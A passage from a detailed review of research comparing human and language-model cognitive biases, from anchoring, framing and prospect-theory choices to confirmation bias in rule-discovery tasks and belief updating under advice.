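Bini and colleagues also tried to remove the biases by putting one sentence before each question that asked the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Averaged over all twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions, though the second increase is only marginally significant. Both gains are small given that the large models gave human-like answers to half or more of the preference questions.

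On the three prospect-theory questions, a four-step recipe for calculating expected utility brought no reliable improvement over the single sentence. A summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. Another possible explanation is that describing people's choices makes a model more likely to repeat them, even when it is then told not to.

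The models also labelled their own reasoning as intuitive or analytical. The rational-investor sentence made the analytical label 11 points more common, and answers with that label were about 40 points more likely to be rational. This fits the idea that calculation helps, but the labels are self-reports, and nobody checked whether the models calculated anything.

### Whether a human-like preference is an error

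Calling the preference answers irrational assumes that expected utility theory is the right standard. This issue arises in one of the prospect-theory questions, which has two scenarios. In the first, the respondent receives $1,000 and then chooses between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. In the second, the respondent receives $2,000 and then chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the sure amount in the first scenario and gamble in the second.

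Both scenarios offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the human pattern in all 100 answers, and Llama 3 70B never did. A choice that always changes with the description fails the consistency test for preference tasks.

This is a fairly mild failure, though. The gamble and the sure amount are worth the same on average, so someone who cares only about the average can choose differently each time without contradicting expected utility theory. The scoring is also stricter than the theory. Bini and colleagues count two sure choices as rational and two gambles as "other", although liking risk is consistent with the theory.

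The case for a single right answer is even weaker in other preference tasks. Expected utility theory permits a great deal of caution, so refusing a single favourable bet is not an error. Knipper and colleagues give the example of a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, and the benchmark scores choosing the sure 100 as biased, even though someone with good reasons for caution would choose it.

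The prompt refers to "whatever you own", but a model owns nothing, so it may be answering as a typical person would. In that case, the human-like answer is a correct prediction and not a mistake. The role instructions provide limited evidence on this. Asking the models to answer as real-world retail investors lowered the share of rational answers by only 3.9 points, as one would expect if they were already answering roughly as ordinary people do. But if this fully explained their answers, asking them to act as a rational investor should have changed the share by far more than 4.3 points.

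Consistency probably matters most to someone who wants advice. An adviser should respect a client's preference, whether cautious or bold, but an adviser who reverses a recommendation when the client describes the same investment as a loss isn't following any stable preference of the client's.

### Anchoring

People's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even one picked by spinning a wheel of fortune. Models do the same in most tests, but the strength of the effect varies greatly with the question. In Malberg and colleagues' budget scenarios, the average score over 20 models was 0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.67 and GPT-4o 0.60, while the small WizardLM-2 7B showed essentially no effect at −0.05.

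Results were more mixed on the anchoring question used by Bini and colleagues, which comes from Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on African countries in the United Nations. Llama 3 70B followed the anchor in all 100 answers, Claude 3 Opus in 57, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in none. Some models' training data may have included the answer or the experiment, whereas the budget scenarios have no true answer, and the anchor is often the only figure in the prompt.

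Newer models also show anchoring. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 (both from 2025), five items for each of six biases from Malberg's benchmark. Only anchoring clearly ran in the human direction, and the effect was large (1.89 standard deviations). Instructing the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five items. With so few items, the reduction just missed statistical significance (*p* = .057), so a larger test would be worthwhile.

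*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* summarises other work on anchoring, with mixed results. In a comparison of eleven models, anchors had less effect on larger models and on reasoning models. Reasoning models were also less affected in price negotiations. However, a 2026 study found that stronger GPT models showed anchoring even when the prompt told them to ignore the anchor. Models are clearly biased in the same direction as people, but it remains unclear whether their bias is stronger or weaker, because these studies did not ask people and models the same uncertain questions.

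### Framing

In Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, changing how the prompt described a situation shifted models' answers in the same direction as people's. The average score for this framing effect was 0.41, one of the highest among the benchmark's 30 biases. In Bini's study, the three models that switched between the sure amount and the gamble also showed this effect.

Knipper and colleagues measured framing with questions in which one option is better. In their example, one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and another has an 83% success rate. The first surgeon's patients survive 89% of the time, so choosing the second because "success" sounds better is a mistake. Scores varied more on framing than on any other bias. OpenAI's o4-mini avoided the biased answer in 94% of cases, while the small Qwen2.5-1.5B did so in only 13%. The surgeon question can be solved with one subtraction, which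 may be why models trained to write out their reasoning did well on framing.

Kraishan reports that four effects were the reverse of the human ones in all seven models: framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (continuing with a failing project because of what one has already spent on it). The reversal was statistically reliable only for framing.

These reversals may be an artifact of how the scores were calculated. Kraishan's printed formula subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer, while Malberg and colleagues' formula does the reverse, and both multiply the result by the same *k*. Unless Kraishan's code also changed the sign of *k*, human-like shifts would get negative scores wherever the benchmark uses its simple formula, and four ordinary human-like biases would look reversed. Anchoring could be unaffected if the benchmark scores it by distance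 from the anchor, as would be natural. The sign difference would explain why items from the same benchmark produced human-like framing in 2024 and the opposite in 2026. The size of the shifts doesn't depend on the sign, so the finding that framing changes the answers holds either way.

### Base rates, conjunctions and syllogisms

Recent models mostly do well on probability questions that people tend to get wrong. Only 12% of participants solved the medical problem described earlier in its original wording. Bini and colleagues found that GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B answered a classic base-rate question correctly in all 100 attempts. Claude 3 Opus never answered it correctly, but it gave the typical human answer only 10 times and something else the other 90.

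A single question cannot show how much weight a respondent gives to base rates. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* uses 24 new scenarios and varies the base rate within each. If a test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, the right answers for base rates of 1%, 10% and 30% are about 8%, 50% and 79%. In terms of log odds, Bayes' rule is a simple sum:

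log odds after the test result = log odds of the base rate + log(detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

On this scale, a perfect reasoner's answers plotted against the base rates form a line with a slope of 1. The line is flat for someone who ignores base rates entirely, and a slope between 0 and 1 shows partial neglect. The researcher also has to check the intercept, because a respondent could track the base rate perfectly and still misjudge the test.

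The study includes current models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In its preliminary screening, models had already scored near the maximum on structured problems of this kind, but the format of the request still affected the answers. In a later stage, a short worked calculation brought errors close to zero. Asking for weights on several candidate answers increased the average distance from the Bayesian answer by 2.75 percentage points and, in a separate task, widened the gap between answers to two equivalent framings by 3.88 points.

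The conjunction fallacy has a similar history, but the findings disagree more. GPT-3 committed it. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 committed it, and neglected base rates, about as often as people do. But GPT-4 and the three other large models in Bini's study made no conjunction errors in 100 attempts each. Bini and colleagues took their question from the 1983 paper that introduced the Linda problem, so memorization is an obvious possible explanation for the difference. In another study, models made the error less often when meaningless strings replaced the trigger words in a modified Linda problem, which suggests that the stereotype in those words caused some of the errors.

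In a 2026 study by Imannezhad and colleagues, GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of its judgements, compared with 58.5% for people. The model's bias was much weaker, but 18.8% is still a high error rate for such a simple rule.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion, but the conclusion does not follow, because many things that need water are not flowers. People accept invalid arguments like this one more often than invalid arguments with absurd conclusions, and they reject some valid arguments whose conclusions they disbelieve.

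Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) that models, like people, judged the validity of syllogisms more accurately when the believable answer was also the logical one. They tested models from before 2024, which lacked today's thinking modes. Newer models' success on probability problems gives some reason to expect a weaker effect, but syllogisms are a different task and need to be tested separately.

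### Loss aversion and other effects of risk

Loss aversion is the part of prospect theory that people most often apply to models, but the evidence for it is poor. Malberg and colleagues report an average score of 0.33, with several models near zero and WizardLM-2 8x22B at 0.73. The flaw in how that test scores gambles makes the result hard to trust as evidence for or against loss aversion. Bini and colleagues found human-like answers in 88% of cases for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 66% for Claude 3 Opus, and 0% for GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B.

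None of the four large models showed the human tendency to overweight small probabilities in any of 100 attempts. This tendency helps explain why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. GPT-4 gave the rational answer 92% of the time, and Llama 3 70B did so 28% of the time. All the other answers were neither the rational answer nor the human one. This counts against the idea that large models take on human preferences all together.

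Models showed the reverse of two related human biases in Malberg's benchmark. Status-quo bias is the tendency to stick with an existing arrangement, and the disposition effect is investors' tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep shares that have fallen. On both tests, the models strongly preferred change on average. Earlier experiments by John Horton and colleagues found a preference for the status quo under different prompts. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* suggests that the prompts are responsible, because they often combine a "status quo" label with a preselected option and a hint that somebody recommends it. A model asked to play a manager facing a decision might also assume that a manager is expected to change something.

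### Omission bias and the pull of "no"

People often judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing. For example, a parent may refuse a vaccine because of a rare side effect, even though the disease poses a larger risk. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, compares models with people on moral dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did.

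Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", whatever the question was, a bias that the human participants did not share. A model with this bias may answer "no" when someone asks whether to report a colleague's misconduct, and "no" again when the same person asks whether to keep quiet about it, which is the opposite advice.

The preference for inaction is less clearly an error than the bias toward answering "no". Many moral philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so the preference may reflect a defensible view, even when it is stronger than most people's. No moral view supports giving opposite advice because of the grammar of the question. The bias toward "no" also makes omission bias harder to measure, because "no" usually means inaction when the question asks whether to do something. To separate the two biases, a study has to ask about each dilemma in both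 forms, whether to act and whether to refrain.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite this work, along with Binz and Schulz's and a study of cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o, for the claim that models often show human cognitive biases in exaggerated form. The results on omission support this claim, but those on conjunctions contradict it, and most other biases lack a matched human sample to test it. The commentary's statements that bias grows with each generation mainly concern social bias and should not be extended to errors of reasoning.

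### Size, prompt detail and thinking

In the broadest comparison of models, Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models for eight biases. Averaged over the biases, the share of instances with bias-consistent answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini, with GPT-4.1 nearly level, to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The benchmark has no human baseline, so these results don't show whether the models are more or less biased than people.

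Larger models do better, up to a point. The seven Qwen2.5 models allow a fairly clean comparison because they differ mainly in size. Their share of unbiased or irrelevant answers rises from 43% at 0.5 billion parameters to 61% at 7 billion and 69% at 32 billion, and stays there at 72 billion. The gain varies by bias, and on representativeness the largest model scores no better than the smallest, though some of those items may penalise a sensible guess.

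According to the paper's abstract, models above 32 billion parameters "can reduce bias in 39.5% of cases", and its conclusion gives a reduction of up to 39.5%. This number equals the gap between the best and worst models (57.3 minus 17.8), so it is probably the percentage-point difference between o4-mini and a tiny model, not an estimate of how bias changes when a model grows past 32 billion parameters.

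More detailed prompts modestly raised average resistance to bias, from 0.610 at the lowest level of detail to 0.655 at the highest. Restating the task clearly, without further detail, produced the best scores on anchoring and confirmation bias. For representativeness, the same restatement lowered resistance from 0.442 to 0.396, perhaps by drawing attention to the stereotype, but the score recovered when the prompt gave more specific instructions about how to answer.

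The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes models less biased. Knipper and colleagues conclude that reasoning models resist framing better but show no comparable gain on other biases. Their own scores look more favourable for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that beats the equally large Qwen2.5-32B on all eight biases, with an average of 0.800 against 0.694. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.738, about the same as the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B at 0.740.

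Kraishan ran a more direct test of thinking by varying how much of it a model could do. The experiment compared each reasoning model with a similar model that answers at once, or with the same model with thinking turned off, and limited thinking to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. In all four model families, the thinking version's answers shifted slightly more between control and treatment prompts, but the average difference was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, too small to distinguish from chance. No model's shifts reliably shrank as it used more thinking tokens.

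In Kraishan's experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens of reasoning per question whatever the limit, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620. The results show that a few hundred tokens of reasoning did not help on these management scenarios, but the experiment did not test several thousand. The scenarios may also explain the contrast with QwQ-32B. Reasoning can expose an arithmetic mistake, as in the question about the surgeons, but a budget scenario has no correct figure to check an answer against.

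The table brings together the best available comparison for each bias. "Human-like" in the last column refers to direction only.

| Bias | People | Models | Models tested | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Index of about 0.36 with a wheel of fortune | Average score 0.39 on a different scale (Malberg and colleagues); large effect in seven models (Kraishan) | 20 models current in 2024; 7 models, mostly from 2025 | Human-like; relative strength unknown |
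| Framing | Choices change with equivalent wording | Average score 0.41 (Malberg and colleagues); reported as reversed by Kraishan, with a doubtful sign | Same two sets | Human-like in the larger study |
| Base-rate neglect | 12% correct on the medical problem | Three of four large models always correct on another classic question (Bini and colleagues) | Models from 2023–2024 | Mostly weaker |
| Conjunction fallacy | 58.5% violations | 18.8% violations (Imannezhad and colleagues) | GPT-5, study from 2026 | Weaker |
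| Belief bias in syllogisms | Believable conclusions seem valid | Same pattern (Lampinen and colleagues) | Models from before 2024 | Human-like; current models untested here |
| Loss aversion | Losses weigh more than equal gains | Human-like answers from 0% to 88% (Bini and colleagues) | Four large models from 2023–2024 | Varies by model |
| Overweighting of small probabilities | Common | No human-like answers (Bini and colleagues) | Same four models | Absent |
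| Status-quo bias | Preference for the existing state | Preference for change on average (Malberg and colleagues) | 20 models current in 2024 | Reversed, but other prompts disagree |
| Omission bias | Preference for inaction | Stronger preference for inaction (Cheung and colleagues) | Chat models, study from 2025 | Stronger |
| Yes–no bias | Not found in the same study | Most models lean towards "no" (Cheung and colleagues) | Chat models, study from 2025 | Found only in models |

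## Confirmation bias in testing and defending a hypothesis

Confirmation bias is seeking, weighing or reading evidence in ways that favour a hypothesis one already holds. A doctor who suspects pneumonia, for example, may order only tests that she expects to show it, or she may read an unclear X-ray as a sign of it. She may also keep the diagnosis after a clear result against it, mainly because she has already written it down. A language model could have any one of these faults, in choosing tests, weighing evidence or failing to give up an earlier answer, without the others, but benchmarks usually give confirmation bias a single score.

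Not all researchers divide the subject this way. Huang and colleagues, following a 1995 article by Joshua Klayman, also include selective recall, in which people remember evidence that supports their hypothesis. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, a 2025 paper, defines confirmation bias in models as amplifying the assumptions in a user's prompt, which is closer to sycophancy. The oldest experiment in the field concerns only the choice of tests.

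### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule he had in mind. They tried to discover it by writing down other sets of three numbers (triples) with a reason for each, and he told them whether each triple fit. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, he said so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order", which is much broader than the rules that 2, 4, 6 brings to mind. A student who guesses "add 2 each time" and tests only triples that fit this guess will therefore get a yes every time, even though the guess is wrong.

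One 19-year-old student tried 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5. All four fit, and she announced that each number is two more than the last. After hearing that this was wrong, she tried 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99, and announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. After two more triples, she announced that the gaps are equal, which is almost the same rule. Her next triple, 12, 8, 4, was the first that didn't fit, and she announced that one always adds the same number. She then tried 1, 4, 9, her first triple with unequal gaps. It fit, which refuted all four of her earlier rules, and she announced the correct rule after 17 minutes.

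Six of the 29 students announced the correct rule on their first attempt, and 21 had found it by the end. The six had tried an average of 8 triples before announcing a rule, while the 22 whose first announcement was wrong had tried 3.7. (One student never announced a rule.) Wason also calculated an incompatible-to-compatible ratio, the number of times a triple contradicted a student's idea divided by the number of times it fit. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22. Fifteen of the 22 had proposed no triples that contradicted any of their stated reasons.

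He checked each written reason against the triple it came with and against every later triple up to the announcement. The student's first four triples give ten such comparisons. Two are incompatible, because 1, 3, 5 contradicts the "even numbers" she had given as her reason for two earlier triples, so her ratio of incompatible to compatible comparisons up to that point is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. But she may have moved on to another idea without trying to refute anything. This matters for later comparisons because the ratio rises when people change their minds as well as when they try to break their current guess, and students who proposed more triples had more chances to do both.

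### When a fitting test can refute the guess

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) objected that proposing triples that fit one's guess is not the same as avoiding refutation. They called proposing such triples the positive test strategy. Their examples for the guess "increasing by 2" show that whether the strategy can expose a wrong guess depends on how the guess relates to the true rule.

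| True rule | Fitting triple that refutes the guess | Contradicting triple that refutes the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | None exists | 2, 4, 7 (answer: yes) |
| Three even numbers | 1, 3, 5 (answer: no) | 4, 6, 2 (answer: yes) |
| Consecutive even numbers | 1, 3, 5 (answer: no) | None exists |

Suppose a student guesses that the rule is "numbers increasing by two" and proposes 1, 3, 5 because it fits the guess. If the true rule is "three even numbers", the student will hear "no" and learn that the guess is wrong. If the true rule is "consecutive even numbers", only a triple that fits the guess can reveal the mistake, so a student who proposed only triples that don't fit would never find out.

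They also worked out which kind of test is more likely to refute a guess when nobody knows how it relates to the truth. Suppose the guess and the true rule each cover the same share *p* of all cases. Some share *d* then falls under the guess but not the rule, and an equal share falls under the rule but not the guess. The chances of refutation are

fitting test: *d* ÷ *p*

contradicting test: *d* ÷ (1 − *p*)

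so the fitting test is (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* times as likely to refute the guess. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 people have a disease, and a doctor has singled out 100 people as the ones at risk, of whom 50 are ill. Examining someone in the risk group has a 50% chance of showing that the doctor's rule is wrong. Examining someone outside it has a chance of 50 in 9,900, or about 0.5%.

Klayman and Ha argue that people mostly investigate things that are rare in this sense, such as diseases, so the positive test strategy is often the better one. It fails in the 2-4-6 task because the hypothesis "increasing by 2" covers only a small share of the triples that fit the rule "increasing". The students still went wrong, but on this account they were using a generally good method on a task designed to defeat it.

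They also describe a 1980 experiment by Ryan Tweney and colleagues that changed only how the experimenter gave the answers. The experimenter called triples in increasing order "DAX" and all others "MED". Participants did much better at discovering the rule, even though they proposed even fewer triples that contradicted the rule they were testing. They treated DAX and MED as two rules and looked for examples of each, which helped because someone whose idea of DAX is too narrow needs to test triples they expect to be MED.

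### Language models on the same task

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted the task to test language models. The model sees one triple that fits a hidden rule, then alternates for 45 turns between guessing the rule and proposing a new triple. It is told whether each proposed triple fits but not whether its guesses are right. An episode counts as a success if any guess is right.

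The 16 hidden rules were divided into four sets, and each rule was paired with its set's five starting triples, making 80 episodes. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime", "never increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime", and each of these is the hidden rule in one episode that starts with that triple. One language model judged whether a guess matched the hidden rule. Another turned each guess into a short program, which checked whether the next triple fit the guess. One of the researchers checked 200 decisions of each kind by hand and agreed with 198 of the first kind and 197 of the second.

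The eleven "models" in the paper are really eleven settings of eight models, because three Qwen3 models appear both with and without their thinking mode. These are the results without any special instructions:

| Setting | Success | Right at the first guess | Incompatible-to-compatible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 1% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 18% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 23% | 0.50 |
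| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% | 5% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 11% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 21% | 9% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking | 34% | 13% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 41% | 15% | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, thinking | 35% | 8% | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B, thinking | 50% | 11% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 73% | 9% | 0.66 |

Every ratio is below 1, so all the models proposed fitting triples more often than contradicting ones. In that sense they show the bias.

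The effect of thinking mode is harder to reconcile with the idea that the bias explains failure. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B's success rose from 33% to 41%, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, or from one contradicting triple in three to about one in eight. The two smaller Qwen3 models changed in the same way. Jhaveri and colleagues accept that thinking mode's advantage cannot come from less confirmation bias, although they write in their introduction that recent reasoning models have both higher success and lower bias.

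The contrast is sharper when episodes with a correct first guess are excluded. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B succeeded in 26 of the 80 episodes, but in 18 of them its first guess, made before any testing, was right, so testing led it to the rule in only 8. With thinking, testing led it to the rule in 21 episodes, with a much smaller share of contradicting triples. GPT-4o never reached a rule by testing, although it had 45 turns in each of the 71 episodes where its first guess was wrong. Perhaps thinking mostly helps a model come up with a better guess from the answers it already has.

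The settings without thinking are also an extreme case, because the format allowed only one line per turn. Those models wrote about 7 to 15 tokens each turn, while the thinking models wrote roughly 1,000 to 1,800. An ordinary model that could write out its reasons first might do better than the models tested here without thinking.

Gemini's 73% is not comparable to the 21 of 29 students (72%) who found the rule, because the tasks differ too much. The students had to commit to an announcement and learned whether it was right. A model can guess every turn without penalty, and one correct guess counts as success even if the model abandons it on the next turn. The ratios are not comparable either, since Jhaveri and colleagues compare each triple only with the latest guess, whereas Wason also compared it with all the earlier reasons.

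### How much the ratio explains

Across models and prompts, higher ratios went with higher success rates. This may partly reflect general ability, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate in the table and nearly the highest ratio. Comparing solved and unsolved episodes within one model avoids this problem. Without special instructions, Gemini's ratio was 0.85 in solved episodes and 0.56 in unsolved ones, and QwQ-32B's was 0.66 and 0.31. But in thinking mode, the two smaller Qwen3 models had slightly lower ratios when they succeeded (0.10 against 0.15 for the 8-billion-parameter model). All these differences are much smaller than the gap between 1.79 and 0.24 among the students, and the higher ratios in solved episodes could be partly due to easier rules.

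In a further check, Jhaveri and colleagues gave the models a list of candidate rules and told them that all were equally likely. This removes the advantage of a model that happens to favour the right kind of rule from the start. The ratio still correlated with success, but the correlation was only 0.34. Telling Qwen3-14B to test opposites more than doubled its ratio, from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79%. The researchers attributed this to the easier task, which left little room for improvement.

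Klayman and Ha's objection seems to apply to much of this test. Jhaveri and colleagues mention it but reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. Most are, but "all prime", "all cube numbers" and "all end with 1" each cover fewer than 1 in 500 of the possible triples. Whether the objection applies depends on whether the guess lies inside the hidden rule. Suppose a model starts from 89, 67, 13 and guesses "descending" when the hidden rule is "all prime". If it proposes 90, 60, 10, which fits the guess, the answer is no, and this rules out the guess.

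Treating each rule in a set of four as the hidden rule, and each of the other three as the model's wrong guess, gives 48 pairs across the sets. In 4 of these pairs, every triple that fits the guess also fits the hidden rule, as when the guess is "descending" and the hidden rule is "the third number is the smallest". In the other 44, at least one triple that fits the guess breaks the hidden rule, so testing it would refute the guess. Models also make guesses outside these sets, often narrower ones, so tests that fit the guess are probably less able to refute it than these counts suggest. Still, a low ratio is weaker evidence of a fault here than in the 2-4-6 task, where every triple that fitted a natural guess also fitted the rule.

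A better measure would count how many of the remaining plausible rules each triple could eliminate. The triple 90, 60, 10 would score above zero, but a triple that contradicts the hypothesis would score zero if the model could already predict the answer.

### Two remedies from research on people

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt that had helped people. Dual-Goal is the DAX and MED version of the task, so the model must state a rule for each label at every guess. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick one feature of the example, propose a triple that is opposite in that feature and see whether it still fits the rule. For example, given 12, −36, −36, a model that picks the equality of the last two numbers as the feature would try a triple in which they differ.

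According to the abstract, such instructions raise the rate of discovery "from 42% to 56% on average", but the improvement is less even in the full results.

| Average success | Six thinking settings | Five other settings | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42% | 19% | 32% |
| Dual-Goal | 57% | 13% | 37% |
| Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 25% | 41% |

In the thinking settings alone, the average rose from 42% to 56%, with the second figure averaged over the two interventions. Over all eleven settings, it rose from 32% to 39%. Dual-Goal made models worse without thinking. Think-in-Opposites improved results in ten of the eleven settings and made no difference for Qwen3-8B without thinking, although the paper reports an improvement in all eleven.

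Some of the harm from Dual-Goal occurred before any testing. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-32B got 18 first guesses right with the ordinary prompt and 8 with Dual-Goal, and under Dual-Goal it never found a rule by testing. Having to write two rules at once without being able to reason first may have made its guesses worse.

For the thinking models, Dual-Goal raised average success across the six settings from about 14% to 72% on rules about signs, such as "all negative", but lowered it from about 65% to 57% on rules about number properties, such as "all prime". Jhaveri and colleagues conclude from the same breakdown that the effects do not concentrate in a single kind of rule. The breakdown supports this for Think-in-Opposites, which helped on average with all four kinds, but much less for Dual-Goal. Asking for the opposite of a rule may simply draw a model's attention to plus and minus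 signs.

The interventions also raised the ratio in 18 of 22 comparisons. In the thinking settings, the average rose from 0.30 to 0.65 with Dual-Goal and to 0.46 with Think-in-Opposites, although the two improved success by almost the same amount. Prompts that make a model look for counterexamples seem to help it find rules when it can think before answering, but the number of contradicting triples it proposes is a poor guide to how much they help.

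### Training a model to test its guesses

A prompt works only when someone includes it, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to build the habit into the Qwen3 models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a set of examples. A "teacher" model played 1,600 episodes with the Think-in-Opposites prompt. They then used 72,000 examples to train a "student" model to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and choice of triple when given the ordinary prompt. The hidden rules in these episodes differed from those in the final test.

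When Qwen3-32B learned from its own output in this way, its success rate with the ordinary prompt rose from 41% to 64%. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 21% to 35% after learning from itself, a gain that just missed statistical significance, and to 59% after learning from the larger model. But learning from the larger model's ordinary play, with no mention of opposites, also raised it to 44%. So about 23 points of the 38-point gain came from copying a stronger model, and about 15 came from the opposites.

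It is less certain whether the habit carries over to other tasks. In the Blicket test, which psychologists devised to study causal reasoning in children, some objects switch on a machine when placed on it, and the player has to find out which ones and by what rule. The rule may be that any one of these objects is enough, or that all of them are required. After training on number triples, Qwen3-32B improved from 57% to 77% on this test. The smaller model improved only from 32% to 34%, and no version of its training produced a significant gain.

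The researchers also gave both models competition mathematics problems, told them when an answer was wrong and allowed up to five more attempts. On these problems the smaller model improved, from 33% to 60% on the AIME 2025 exam and from 30% to 40% on a harder set. The larger model's gains were small and not significant, so neither model improved reliably on both new tasks.

The mathematics result may also have another explanation. The training consisted of long episodes in which a model receives feedback and tries again, and this practice could improve its retries whether or not it tends to look for counterexamples. Training a model on ordinary episodes and giving it the same mathematics problems would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports no such comparison for mathematics.

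### Weighing evidence against a conclusion

The answers in the 2-4-6 task are unambiguous, so the task shows little about how a model weighs evidence. *DERELAB* (2026) tests this with default reasoning, in which a conclusion holds only until an exception turns up. If birds normally fly and Tweety is a bird, a model should conclude that Tweety flies, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. The benchmark also covers inheritance reasoning, in which the members of a category take on its properties.

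The models showed statistically significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type when new evidence went against the earlier conclusion. For most models, the bias was stronger in default reasoning, where the updates are more varied and include conflicts between sources and deliberate distractors. *DERELAB* attributes one Gemma 4 model's apparent lack of bias to the order of the questions.

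Thinking mode suppressed Qwen3-32B's bias in weighing evidence. But it also led the model to propose a much smaller share of contradicting triples in the rule-discovery task, so by this measure the model became more biased in choosing tests. This is a good reason not to combine the two measures into one score for confirmation bias.

However, *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) cites studies in which step-by-step reasoning amplified a model's early commitments instead of correcting them, and others in which models acting as judges favoured answers close to their own. A model can use reasoning to check an answer or to justify one, and which it does may depend on its training and on what it has already written.

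### Holding on to an earlier answer

Experimenters can hide a model's earlier answer from it to test how remembering that answer affects a later choice, which is hard to do with people because they usually remember what they answered. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave the model advice from a fictitious second language model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, from 50% to 100%, and asked for a final choice. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank, and the first answer was either visible or replaced by "xx".

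Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 conditions. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when that answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. It never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank or agreed with it.

When the model's first answer is hidden, some changes of answer are due to chance, because the model may choose differently the second time. The condition with a hidden answer and blank advice measures how often this happens. Giving a visible answer some weight could be reasonable, but only a little, since the answer comes from the same knowledge that the model can draw on again. Kumaran and colleagues found that showing the model its answer also raised its confidence in that answer, and they compare the effect to choice-supportive bias in people.

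One might expect a model that clings to its answer to dismiss criticism, but the opposite happened. Bayes' rule gives the standard. If a model is 75% confident in option B, and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses B too, its confidence should become

(0.75 × 0.70) ÷ (0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30) = 87.5%

If the adviser chooses A, it should become

(0.75 × 0.30) ÷ (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 56.25%

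Opposing advice should therefore lower confidence by about 19 points, while agreeing advice should raise it by only 12.5, so a larger fall than rise is not in itself a mistake. To account for this, Kumaran and colleagues divided each observed change by the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. They found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview gave far too much weight to opposing advice compared with agreeing advice, and also tended to stick with a visible answer.

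People who show confirmation bias tend to err in the other direction. Klayman and Ha mention research in which people discredit or reinterpret information that counts against their hypothesis. The models also tend to keep an earlier answer, but they don't defend it in this way, at least when the challenge comes as advice with a stated accuracy. The experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show how people would handle the same advice about latitudes. It also doesn't contradict *DERELAB*, where the evidence against a conclusion is a new fact the model has to reason about rather than a stated opposing answer.

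Models' tendency to stick to answers they can see may also affect the rule-discovery results. In that task, a model sees all its earlier guesses at every turn, but the software removes its earlier reasoning. In a sample episode from Jhaveri and colleagues, the model guesses three times in a row that the second and third numbers are equal, when the hidden rule is that all three are even. Replacing its earlier guesses with "xx" would show how much of this repetition comes from seeing them and how much comes from a poor choice of triples.

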